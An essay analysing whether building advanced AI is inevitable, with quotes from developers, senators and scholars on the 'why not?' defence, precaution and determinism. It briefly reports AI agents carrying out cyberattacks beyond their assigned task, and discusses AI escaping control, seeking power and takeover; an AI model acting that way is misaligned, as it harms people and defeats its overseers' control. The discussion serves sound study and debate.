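# Is building AI inevitable? The inevitability argument, the "why not?" defence and the precautionary principle

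## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A few very large companies are racing to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Various writers call such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, at the upper end, superintelligence. Some of the people leading this work have warned that it could end in catastrophe. When critics ask why they carry on, two answers are common. One is that somebody will build it anyway, which the philosopher Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, calls the inevitability argument. The other, the "why not?" defence, is to ask in return why they shouldn't.

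Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the systems she helps build will escape human control and kill a great many people. When her brother asks why she does it, she might say, "If I quit, they'd fill my job within a month and the same model would come out on the same day." Or she might say, "Why wouldn't I? Nobody has shown that it will go wrong, and it could cure a lot of diseases." It's easy to drift from one answer to the other without noticing, but her brother would need quite different facts to respond to each.

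The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, names two broad kinds of danger: accidents in which people lose control of an AGI system, and abuse of its power by a person, a company or a government. Such fears are common in the field. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, more than a third of 2,778 researchers polled in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of seriously bad outcomes, perhaps even human extinction, though the poll measures opinion rather than the danger itself. As for benefits, Eisikovits grants that AI looks promising for working out protein structures, medical imaging and drug discovery. The larger hope is that a superior intelligence could deflect asteroids, limit climate change and prevent extinctions generally. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls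 this the most compelling objection to his own case for caution, but replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that ours has created several new threats to its survival. It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires advanced AI. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, thinks AI tools under firm human control could deliver cures and scientific discoveries without the same existential risk.

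### The inevitability argument, step by step

Written out, the researcher's first answer goes like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer does.
2. So one developer's work does not change whether the risk arises.
3. Nobody has to answer for what they cannot change.
4. So the developer owes nobody a justification for the risk.

Step 1 is a forecast and step 3 is a moral principle. Anyone who accepts both and agrees that step 2 follows from step 1 must accept the conclusion.

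The forecast is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. If ten companies are building advanced AI, the other nine might carry on if any one of them stopped, but AI might still not arrive if all ten stopped. Someone can also consistently expect AI without thinking it unstoppable. Amy wrote in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a newcomer's post on the forum LessWrong, that she was convinced AGI was coming but not that it was inevitable, and asked whether people couldn't simply decide not to build it.

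People who use "inevitable" to mean "unstoppable" usually rely, knowingly or not, on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) rejects the strong form of this view because it fails across much of human history. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) similarly argues that if feasibility were enough, people would have built every feasible technology, yet many promising ones came to nothing.

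That answers only the strict version. The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a milder one, technological momentum, in which a technical system becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and institutions build up around it. A society can steer a new technology fairly easily early on, but later it can do so only with difficulty, if at all. For example, American cities that grew up after the car have homes and shops spaced for driving, and no single decision will now undo that. Because momentum comes in degrees, anyone who uses "inevitable" to mean momentum should be able to say roughly how much has built up and what it would take to change course.

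The move from step 1 to step 2 seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Even if somebody were certain to build advanced AI, one developer might still affect when it arrives, how safe it is and who controls it. Step 2 depends on her counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. If, to use made-up numbers, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% if she stays in her job and 9.99% if she leaves, her effect is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplied by eight billion people, that small difference comes to 800,000 expected deaths. Step 2 therefore requires her effect to be zero or extraordinarily close to it, and "they'd fill my job within a month" doesn't establish that.

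The effect could also have the opposite sign. Carl Shulman, commenting under Sharpe's post, argued that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less slack for safety work when it counted most. Another commenter, Larks, answered that China might slow down too, because it was copying the leader's models. Shulman does not believe that building AI is inevitable; he thinks both governments have the power to stop their own companies. Both commenters are estimating a counterfactual effect, and neither assumes that it is zero.

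"Someone else would do it" combines two ideas. The replacement claim is the factual claim that if one developer abstains, another will build the same thing. The replacement excuse is the moral claim that being replaceable removes or reduces one's responsibility. It's possible to accept either without the other. A prison guard who takes a bribe may know that the next guard on the rota would have taken it, and most people would still say he did wrong. A researcher might believe that being replaceable would excuse her, and then discover that she isn't replaceable. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the idea that AI is inevitable, gives some reason to suspect that leading researchers aren't replaceable, since pushing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars and so few people can do it that they keep moving between the same companies.

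The replacement excuse also differs from a plea of compulsion, although developers use both, going by the list of excuses in Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*. A person who pleads compulsion says she could not have acted differently. Our researcher could have resigned, but she claims it would have made no difference.

This difference causes trouble for step 3. The principle behind that step resembles the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. (Harry Frankfurt set it out in 1969 in order to attack it.) As stated, it doesn't help the researcher, because she could have done otherwise. She needs a stronger principle, about outcomes. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome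 only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what everyone else did. On that definition, if the replacement claim is true, she isn't responsible for the outcome.

The problem is that this definition clears many others along with her. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the same definition and considers two factories, either of which can kill the fish by dumping a pollutant. Neither factory can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump. So if both dump at the same time, the fish die and neither factory is responsible, which the paper calls a responsibility gap. The definition also implies that a factory that dumps alone is not responsible, as long as the two choose simultaneously. But if factory B chooses second, sees that factory A held back, and dumps anyway, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. Anyone who accepts this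 strong form of step 3 for AI developers should be ready to accept it for polluters too, and readers who find the simultaneous case absurd have a reason to reject it.

People who give the inevitability argument often add a supplement: since advanced AI is coming, careful people should be the ones to build it. *On Inevitability* puts the executive's version as "we need to build it first, and build it right". This supplement contradicts step 2. If careful builders make a better outcome more likely, then it matters who builds, and the researcher's work does change the risk. She then has to explain whether her company is more careful than the one that would take its place, and whether its entry into the race makes the others hurry. The supplement may well be a good justification for building advanced AI, but it can't be combined with the claim that no justification is needed.

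### The "why not?" defence

The researcher's second answer has a different structure:

1. People may build what they like unless somebody shows sufficient reason against it.
2. Nobody has shown sufficient reason against building advanced AI.
3. So developers may build it.

No step in the defence relies on a prediction that anyone else will build advanced AI, so it would work just as well for the only company able to build it. The defence depends on the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the argument or evidence. If the side that bears the burden fails to meet it, the question is decided against that side. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so if its evidence is too weak the defendant is acquitted, even though nobody has proved him innocent. (How strong the evidence has to be is a separate matter, called the standard of proof.) The evidence about advanced AI is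 too incomplete for anyone to demonstrate either that it will be catastrophic or that it won't, so whichever side bears the burden will probably lose. The outcome therefore depends heavily on step 1.

In technology policy, the general form of this defence is called "permissionless innovation". Dotson quotes a definition by Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, which holds that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. Dotson criticises both this outlook and technological determinism, but he distinguishes them. A technological determinist reasons from "can" to "ought" and tells everyone to adapt, whereas a defender of permissionless innovation concedes, at least to some extent, that nobody knows where a technology will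 lead, and wants to let innovators find out.

The two answers are in tension. Anyone who says that AI is coming regardless treats the choice as closed, so no objection could make a difference, while anyone who asks "why not?" has in effect promised to stop if a critic gives a good enough reason. A person can consistently believe both that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and that building it is fine. The problem comes when someone uses one answer to avoid objections to the other. When the brother produces strong evidence of danger, as "why not?" invited him to do, his sister replies that AI will be built anyway. When he points out that governments could stop it, she replies that nobody has given them a reason to. Whether or not her case is strong, he has no hope of changing her mind until she says which answer she is relying on.

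The precautionary principle sets the opposite default, "better safe than sorry". Where an activity threatens serious harm, people may take protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will come. The principle is a family of rules that vary widely in strength. A 1998 conference at Wingspread, in the United States, produced a strong one, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent does not have to prove safety with certainty, only up to some threshold, and people can argue about where that threshold should be. Klotz applies the principle to AGI by asking developers to show that the risks are manageable, though he does not ask for a ban. Under such a rule, developers cannot dismiss a credible threat by saying that nobody has proved the harm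 will happen. The argument that somebody will build it anyway is harder for the principle to deal with, because a precaution that only one developer takes may protect nobody. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that if the world had solved its coordination problem perfectly, it could simply apply the precautionary principle collectively.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

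Much of the public argument uses the wrong kind of evidence. A new AI model that beats every previous one is evidence that advanced AI is feasible, but it provides little evidence about whether people could agree not to build it.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever one developer does | The history of technologies that people stopped, delayed or built anyway; formal models of competition; the recent conduct of companies and governments |
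| One developer's work does not change the risk | Estimates of who else could do the work, how soon and how carefully |
| Nobody has to answer for what they cannot change | Philosophical argument and test cases; experiments and surveys reveal how people judge, which is a different thing from who is right |
| Careful people had better build it | The safety records of the companies; signs that a new competitor makes the others speed up |
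| Building is permitted until critics show sufficient reason against it | Argument about who should carry a risk; the track record of precautionary rules and of permissive ones |

Documents are the best evidence of who makes these arguments and what they stand to gain. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), for example, argues that an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presents AGI as a natural unfolding of history rather than a series of choices. Eisikovits points out that AI companies make their money when people adopt the technology, so they have an obvious interest in its seeming inevitable. That interest is a reason to check the forecast more carefully, though not a reason to think it false.

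People also hear the forecast and act on it. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in AI's power to transform society creates competitive pressure to develop it first. Dotson describes a similar loop in politics, where officials who think that technology cannot be steered stop trying to steer it, and it then develops unsteered. A race among companies that all believe in it is therefore rather weak evidence that nobody could have prevented it.

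## How developers, officials and commentators have stated it

People have made the inevitability argument in private email, in Senate hearings and in long essays by the heads of AI companies. It helps to ask which decision each speaker was defending. A document can show that someone used the argument and for what purpose, but not that the forecast is true. It is also poor evidence of motive, because someone who wants to build AI for money or fame may give the same reason as someone who believes there is no alternative.

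### Early forecasts

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had no AI company to defend, gave one of the earliest versions of the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He used the term "the Singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Vinge argued that the Singularity would come even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought automation offers such large economic and military advantages that anyone who forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

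That reasoning works best against a ban by one country, and is much weaker against a ban that every government joins and can check. Vinge still thought people's choices could make a difference. He wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the starting conditions so that things turn out less badly. He was trying to shift his audience's attention from prevention to preparation, and subtitled the paper "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

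The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast using a different argument. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology gives people better tools for making the next, so progress keeps speeding up. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write in *The Stories We Govern By* that Vinge and Kurzweil popularised the idea that AI would inevitably overtake human intelligence. Kurzweil's law extends a trend from periods when people were investing heavily in better machines, so it gives little guidance about what would happen if they decided not to.

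### Reasons to start a company

By 2015 the forecast had become a reason to start an AI project. On 25 May that year Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through a lawsuit between them and is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied the same evening that it was "probably worth a conversation", and by the end of the year they and several others had founded OpenAI.

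Altman gave the forecast in two sentences, without reasons, and spent the rest of the email on who should build AI and how. Because he wasn't writing for the public, the email is better evidence of what he believed than a company essay would be, though he was still pitching to a possible backer. The idea that the right people should build AGI first soon led the founders to disagree about who should control it. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. Sutskever now worried that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk become the dictator.

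Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, reports his explanation that AGI looked as though it was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome. Musk added that he didn't want one company to dominate AI. Campaigning for a pause was a third option, and Musk had taken it four months earlier when he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Altman had wanted a counterweight to Google, and Musk now wanted one to the companies already in the lead, including OpenAI. Both men used the race as a reason to join it, and by joining they increased the pressure on the companies already competing.

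Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible, gave the replacement excuse in its plainest form when he left Google in 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. He was looking back on his work rather than defending a plan, and since he called his reason an excuse, he presumably didn't find it wholly convincing.

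The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed regulation in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, which is closer to the "why not?" defence. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he holds that more technology can solve any material problem, treats regulators as obstacles and dismisses cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists". They call this a kind of determinism, though they acknowledge that he rejects technological determinism in theory. But his main claim is that free markets and new technology are the only route to prosperity. Someone could believe that and still fear that governments will block that route, which seems to be why he wrote the manifesto.

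### The fullest version of the argument

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, make the most detailed case. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody will build AI agents that replace workers, even if some developers choose to build only tools that assist them, because the agents will be so much more useful. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

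The founders first argue that technologies tend to appear soon after the earlier ones they depend on. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The founders also argue that isolated societies converge, since the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, currency and professional armies before they met. They then consider technologies that people have restrained. The United States could do without much nuclear power, they say, because it had coal and gas. Human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", they write, but it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when its advantage is quick and overwhelming,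 as with nuclear weapons, and they put AI in that group.

The double inventions are good evidence for the replacement claim. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so the example doesn't show whether a society could refuse a technology if it wanted to. The founders' case on that point depends on the restrained technologies, which are much harder to interpret because there are few of them and a critic can nearly always find some special reason why restraint held.

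The founders also accept that bans can cause delay, and since they propose to "hasten" automation, they must think that a single company can affect when it arrives. The claim that automation is coming anyway is as good a reason to sit back as to help, so they need their separate argument that automation is desirable because it will bring medical cures and enormous wealth. They finish by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of another startup, replied that people can still choose to develop some technologies faster than others, even if they can't control everything.

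Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a narrower argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that creating powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He applied the replacement claim to both companies and countries. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to convince them to stop without some means of enforcing the agreement.

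This helps to justify Anthropic's own work, but in the essay Amodei used it mainly to argue that democracies should deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them. That would slow those countries by a few years, and the democracies could use the lead to build AI more carefully. The policy is hard to reconcile with the claim about the transistor. If export controls can hold back a large country for years, then powerful AI requires more than a simple recipe, and governments have some power over who gets the other things it requires. Amodei also rejected the belief that doom is inevitable, calling it "false and self-fulfilling". He didn't consider whether the belief that nobody can slow AI down might also be self-fulfilling.

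### Officials and the hearings

Officials have used the same language. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, and found that one of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law officers.

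Dally may well have been right about software that companies had already published, but it doesn't follow that nobody can stop the next, more dangerous system. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do, partly including himself, because the chances of a pause depended on what senators like him were willing to propose. Leach argues that this sort of thinking leads senators to rule out laws that would slow AI.

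Leach also argues that the industry shaped how the senators saw the technology. That's plausible, since many of the witnesses came from the industry, but the quotations don't establish it. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also chose representative passages and didn't count how often each view came up. She acknowledges that Altman, who also testified, never said outright that AI was inevitable. She infers that he assumed it, because he presented only two options: releasing AI gradually, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once.

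Leach also finds it odd that industry representatives called AI unstoppable while warning that regulation could stall it. They could answer, as Vinge did, that regulation would stall it only at home. But then their worry was about which country leads, and calling AI inevitable doesn't settle whether that matters.

Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that official documents in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and gave this as a reason for governments to take the lead.

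### How researchers read the language

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett argues that executives write about AGI as though nobody had chosen it. He bases this on two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research and enormous investment in three words, "deep learning worked".

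Barkett's reading of Altman is persuasive, but there is less evidence for the reading of Amodei. In the key passage, which is about politics, Amodei wrote that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up. Someone could agree with this and still think that building AGI is an open choice. Amodei made the stronger claim about the technology itself fifteen months later.

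Barkett also considers a simpler explanation, that executives talk about inevitability to keep up the value of their companies, and accepts it as partly true. Close reading can't show how much this motive explains, and Barkett acknowledges that it also can't show whether readers believed the essays.

People who want to stop AI also talk about fixed futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harms to marginalised communities. Both organisations oppose much of what the industry is doing. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, about the future, society, science and how much control people have. They concluded that all three treat the future as settled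 unless people adopt the author's own remedy.

That stretches the word "determinism" a long way. A surgeon who says a patient will die without an operation isn't a determinist about the death. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems, so both must think people can still decide. The study does show that alarming predictions are common on every side, at least in these three texts. But that doesn't mean MIRI and DAIR accept the inevitability argument, since accepting it would defeat their proposals.

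### What changed in late 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Eight months earlier, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. His reasons for slowing down, as set out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

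He kept part of the argument. He still maintained that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Even in January he had allowed for a "slight moderation" of the pace, so whether he changed his mind or only his emphasis depends on how much slowing counts as substantial. But in January he had written as if competitors would quickly cancel out any one company's restraint, and in September he was asking those competitors to agree to limits. Altman said he agreed. So did Musk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, though he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead hold back what they had developed.

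Critics soon brought up the companies' financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous and insisted that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed limit on the pace of development might benefit whichever company was ahead. Eisikovits had earlier pointed to the companies' interest in making AI seem inevitable. If an AI company can profit both from saying that AI can't be slowed down and from saying that it should be, its financial interests don't help much in judging which statement is sincere.

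President Trump rejected the slowdown. In remarks quoted by Business Today, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He was saying that he preferred to win the race, not that it was impossible to stop. But his refusal strengthened the inevitability argument for others, because an agreement on AI would be hard to reach without the United States. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. These responses gave developers in either country better grounds for saying that the other side wouldn't stop.

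In November Smith returned to Vinge's position with one change. He wrote in Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, "it's going to happen". In such an explosion, AI improves itself faster and faster until it is far beyond human ability. He thought governments and companies could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but that this would only postpone the explosion. Halving the rate of progress might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which he didn't believe anyone could achieve. Smith was arguing that people spend too much time debating whether an explosion is near, not defending a decision to build.

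His arithmetic shows that slowing down can't prevent an explosion if AI keeps improving and will set one off at some level of ability. The claim that a halt is impossible has much less support, mostly Vinge's point about competition. Smith and Amodei also disagree about how useful the extra years would be. Amodei expects researchers to use them to make AI safer. Smith jokes that we could use them to try some new restaurants, because he thinks an explosion would immediately outpace safety research, however much people had done beforehand.

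On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence work, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would matter a great deal. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he complained of "lazy thinking" in the industry, meaning the view that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is doing it safely. He argued that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

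Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point but noted, in a reply quoted by Common Dreams, that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Wang posted again the next day. "This path is not inevitable", he wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), adding that leadership mattered more than ever and citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Having rejected inevitability, Wang could no longer use it to explain why Meta was building superintelligence. His remaining argument was that it matters who builds it and that Meta's leaders are careful.

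## What "inevitable" can mean

People use "inevitable" for at least five claims about advanced AI, and good evidence for one may not support another. Noah Smith wrote that an intelligence explosion is "going to happen", while Alexandr Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable". Smith was denying that anyone could hold AI back forever, and Wang was talking mainly about whether people stay in charge of it, so they weren't necessarily contradicting each other.

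| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI is physically possible | The laws of nature allow a machine to do the intellectual work of a human brain |
| It will exist at some time | At some point, however distant, somebody has both the means and the wish to build it |
| It will exist unless research stops | Any route that people neglect or forbid eventually becomes so easy that somebody takes it |
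| No single actor can prevent it | Whoever holds back, somebody else goes ahead |
| No group of actors can prevent it soon | Over the next decade or so, enough capable builders would stay out of any agreement or cheat on it |

Most people in the debate accept that advanced AI is physically possible, since the brain is a physical object that produces intelligence. Fisher and Severini name John Searle and Colin McGinn as philosophers who hold that intelligence can only come from biology. But a machine that merely imitated intelligence could still design a weapon or replace an accountant, so their objection matters less to risk than it might seem.

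The claim that advanced AI will exist unless research stops follows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He thinks that leaving the direct route to a capability unfunded only delays it, because better instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy to develop that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. The conjecture could fail if a technology were physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or if people were able to develop it but never did, even though other research continued.

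If everybody obeyed a permanent ban on advanced AI, people would never develop something they could have developed. The conjecture assumes this won't happen, so nobody can use it to prove that such a ban would fail. It also gives no dates, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

An engineer who defends her job by arguing that AI is inevitable needs only the claim about single actors. But a company that makes the same argument against a treaty or law needs the much stronger claim about groups, and being able to replace its engineers easily doesn't support that claim.

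The size of the "single actor" also matters. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier and only two countries in the race, the United States and China. The essay gives no source for this, and Google and Meta would presumably dispute the count of companies. But if the count of countries is even roughly right, the American government is far harder to replace than an American engineer.

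### From "eventually" to "now"

*On Inevitability* compares the argument that machines will surpass us sooner or later, so we may as well build them today, to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" It argues that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including our extinction. It suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", so that something "5-inevitable" is bound to happen within five years, which makes the forecast much easier to check.

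The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location after one hour is unpredictable, although she will certainly have arrived after five. Similarly, someone could be confident that advanced AI will exist by the year 3000 and have no idea whether it will exist by 2035. It would be a mistake to carry that confidence over to the earlier date.

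Barnett and colleagues don't go straight from "it will happen eventually" to "we should do it now". They argue separately that automation is desirable, which is a proper reason to hurry, but that argument doesn't depend on inevitability. The case for or against delay depends on what the extra years are worth. If a disaster were certain, a delay of twenty years would still give billions of people up to twenty more years of life. If advanced AI were going to cure cancer safely, the same delay would cause a great many deaths.

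*On Inevitability* also cites the AI industry's concentration as evidence that advanced AI isn't inevitable in the near term. It argues that the spread of nuclear weapons would once have looked far more inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even a country as poor as North Korea could build them. An agreement among a few very large companies should be easier to make and check than one among thousands of small ones. But the concentration may not last. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some central ideas in AI had to wait until computing was cheap enough to use them. Once it is very cheap, he said, any PhD student can experiment, and somebody will probably find whatever earlier researchers missed. So concentration is a much stronger reason to think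 that people could stop advanced AI soon than that they could stop it for good.

### From "possible" to "inevitable"

In the 1990s, the robotics and AI researchers Kevin Warwick, Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis predicted that machines would dominate humanity. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver (2000) granted that this was possible in principle, but thought such writers tended to confuse possibility with inevitability. Warwick had argued that superior intelligence would be enough to give machines power. Whitby and Oliver replied that the cleverest people don't rule human societies, and that a machine would also need a motive and a lot of practical knowledge about the world.

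They were discussing what machines might do once they existed, but the same kind of question applies to building them. To show that something possible will happen, one has to say who would do it, with what resources and why. For advanced AI, the answer includes money, chips, skilled staff and governments that don't intervene. AI companies currently have all of these, so the gap between possible and likely is much smaller than it was for Warwick's robots. But people supply all of these things and could withdraw them.

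Some of Whitby and Oliver's reasoning looks weaker now. They saw no reason to think that machines would have a motive to dominate unless somebody gave them one, but many safety researchers now argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek it without a malicious programmer. *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, another part of the same paper, went further and called a takeover improbable, partly because Whitby and Oliver expected people in power to adopt safeguards, such as leaving final decisions to humans. That political forecast needed its own evidence, because showing that a takeover isn't inevitable doesn't show that it's unlikely.

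### The determinism debate

Scholars of technology were arguing about inevitability long before anyone could build a useful AI. In a 1967 article, *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate determinism. He thought that inventions come in an order people can do little to change, so the steam mill had to follow the hand mill. He also thought that the machines a society uses shape how it organises work, but that this influence was greatest in one period, when capitalism had released technical change and societies had hardly any institutions for controlling it. On that view, determinism is a condition that a society might escape by building better institutions.

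The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the feeling that technology is out of control in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. One of his ideas, in Dafoe's summary, is that societies adopt one invention after another and drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". No inner logic of technology or law of history requires the outcome, but nobody chooses it either. There is a serious possibility that people will drift in this way into having AI systems they can't control.

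Later sociologists and historians, known as social constructivists, objected to treating technology as a force. When they studied how people developed bicycles or aeroplanes, they found rival designs, dead ends and arguments between people with different interests. At Cornell, where Dafoe began his doctorate, scholars told him that determinism was a straw man.

He wasn't satisfied, because their close studies didn't explain long-run patterns such as the steady growth in the speed of transport. In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, he argued that both sides could be right at different scales. Researchers tend to find choice when they look closely at particular decisions and regularity when they look at centuries. He compares the long-run patterns to the observation, made long before anyone knew about gravity, that high tides follow the moon. Scientists who study how wind and stones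 make waves would be wrong to dismiss that observation because it lacks a mechanism.

Dafoe's own mechanism is military and economic competition. A society can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the society must adopt it or risk losing its resources to the rival. His main example is Japan, which largely gave up firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

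The historian Alex Roland also uses the door metaphor, but to make the opposite point. *Why do we need social singularity?* explains his view that people choose whether to open the door by inventing something, and then whether to walk through it by using the invention. He and Dafoe disagree less than their slogans suggest, because the rivals who do the forcing are also people making choices. Dafoe's mechanism gives good reason to think that one country can't hold out alone for long, but much less reason to think that rivals couldn't agree to hold out together. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

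Historical data give Dafoe some support. *Rise of the war machines* analyses military technology in pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years. World population, contact between regions and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding were strong predictors of change in military technology. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government played no major role. This fits the view that individual states had little control over military technology in the long run. But the societies studied had no practical way to agree worldwide limits on a weapon and inspect one another's workshops, so we can't learn from the study how well such limits would work.

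### Momentum and the Collingridge dilemma

Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum makes the constraint a matter of degree and lets it grow with time. One of his cases, which Dafoe recounts, is British electricity. Britain began with many local power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy. It kept them for a long time although they were expensive, and then changed to a national grid when the cost became excessive. (Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament created the board that built the grid in 1926.)

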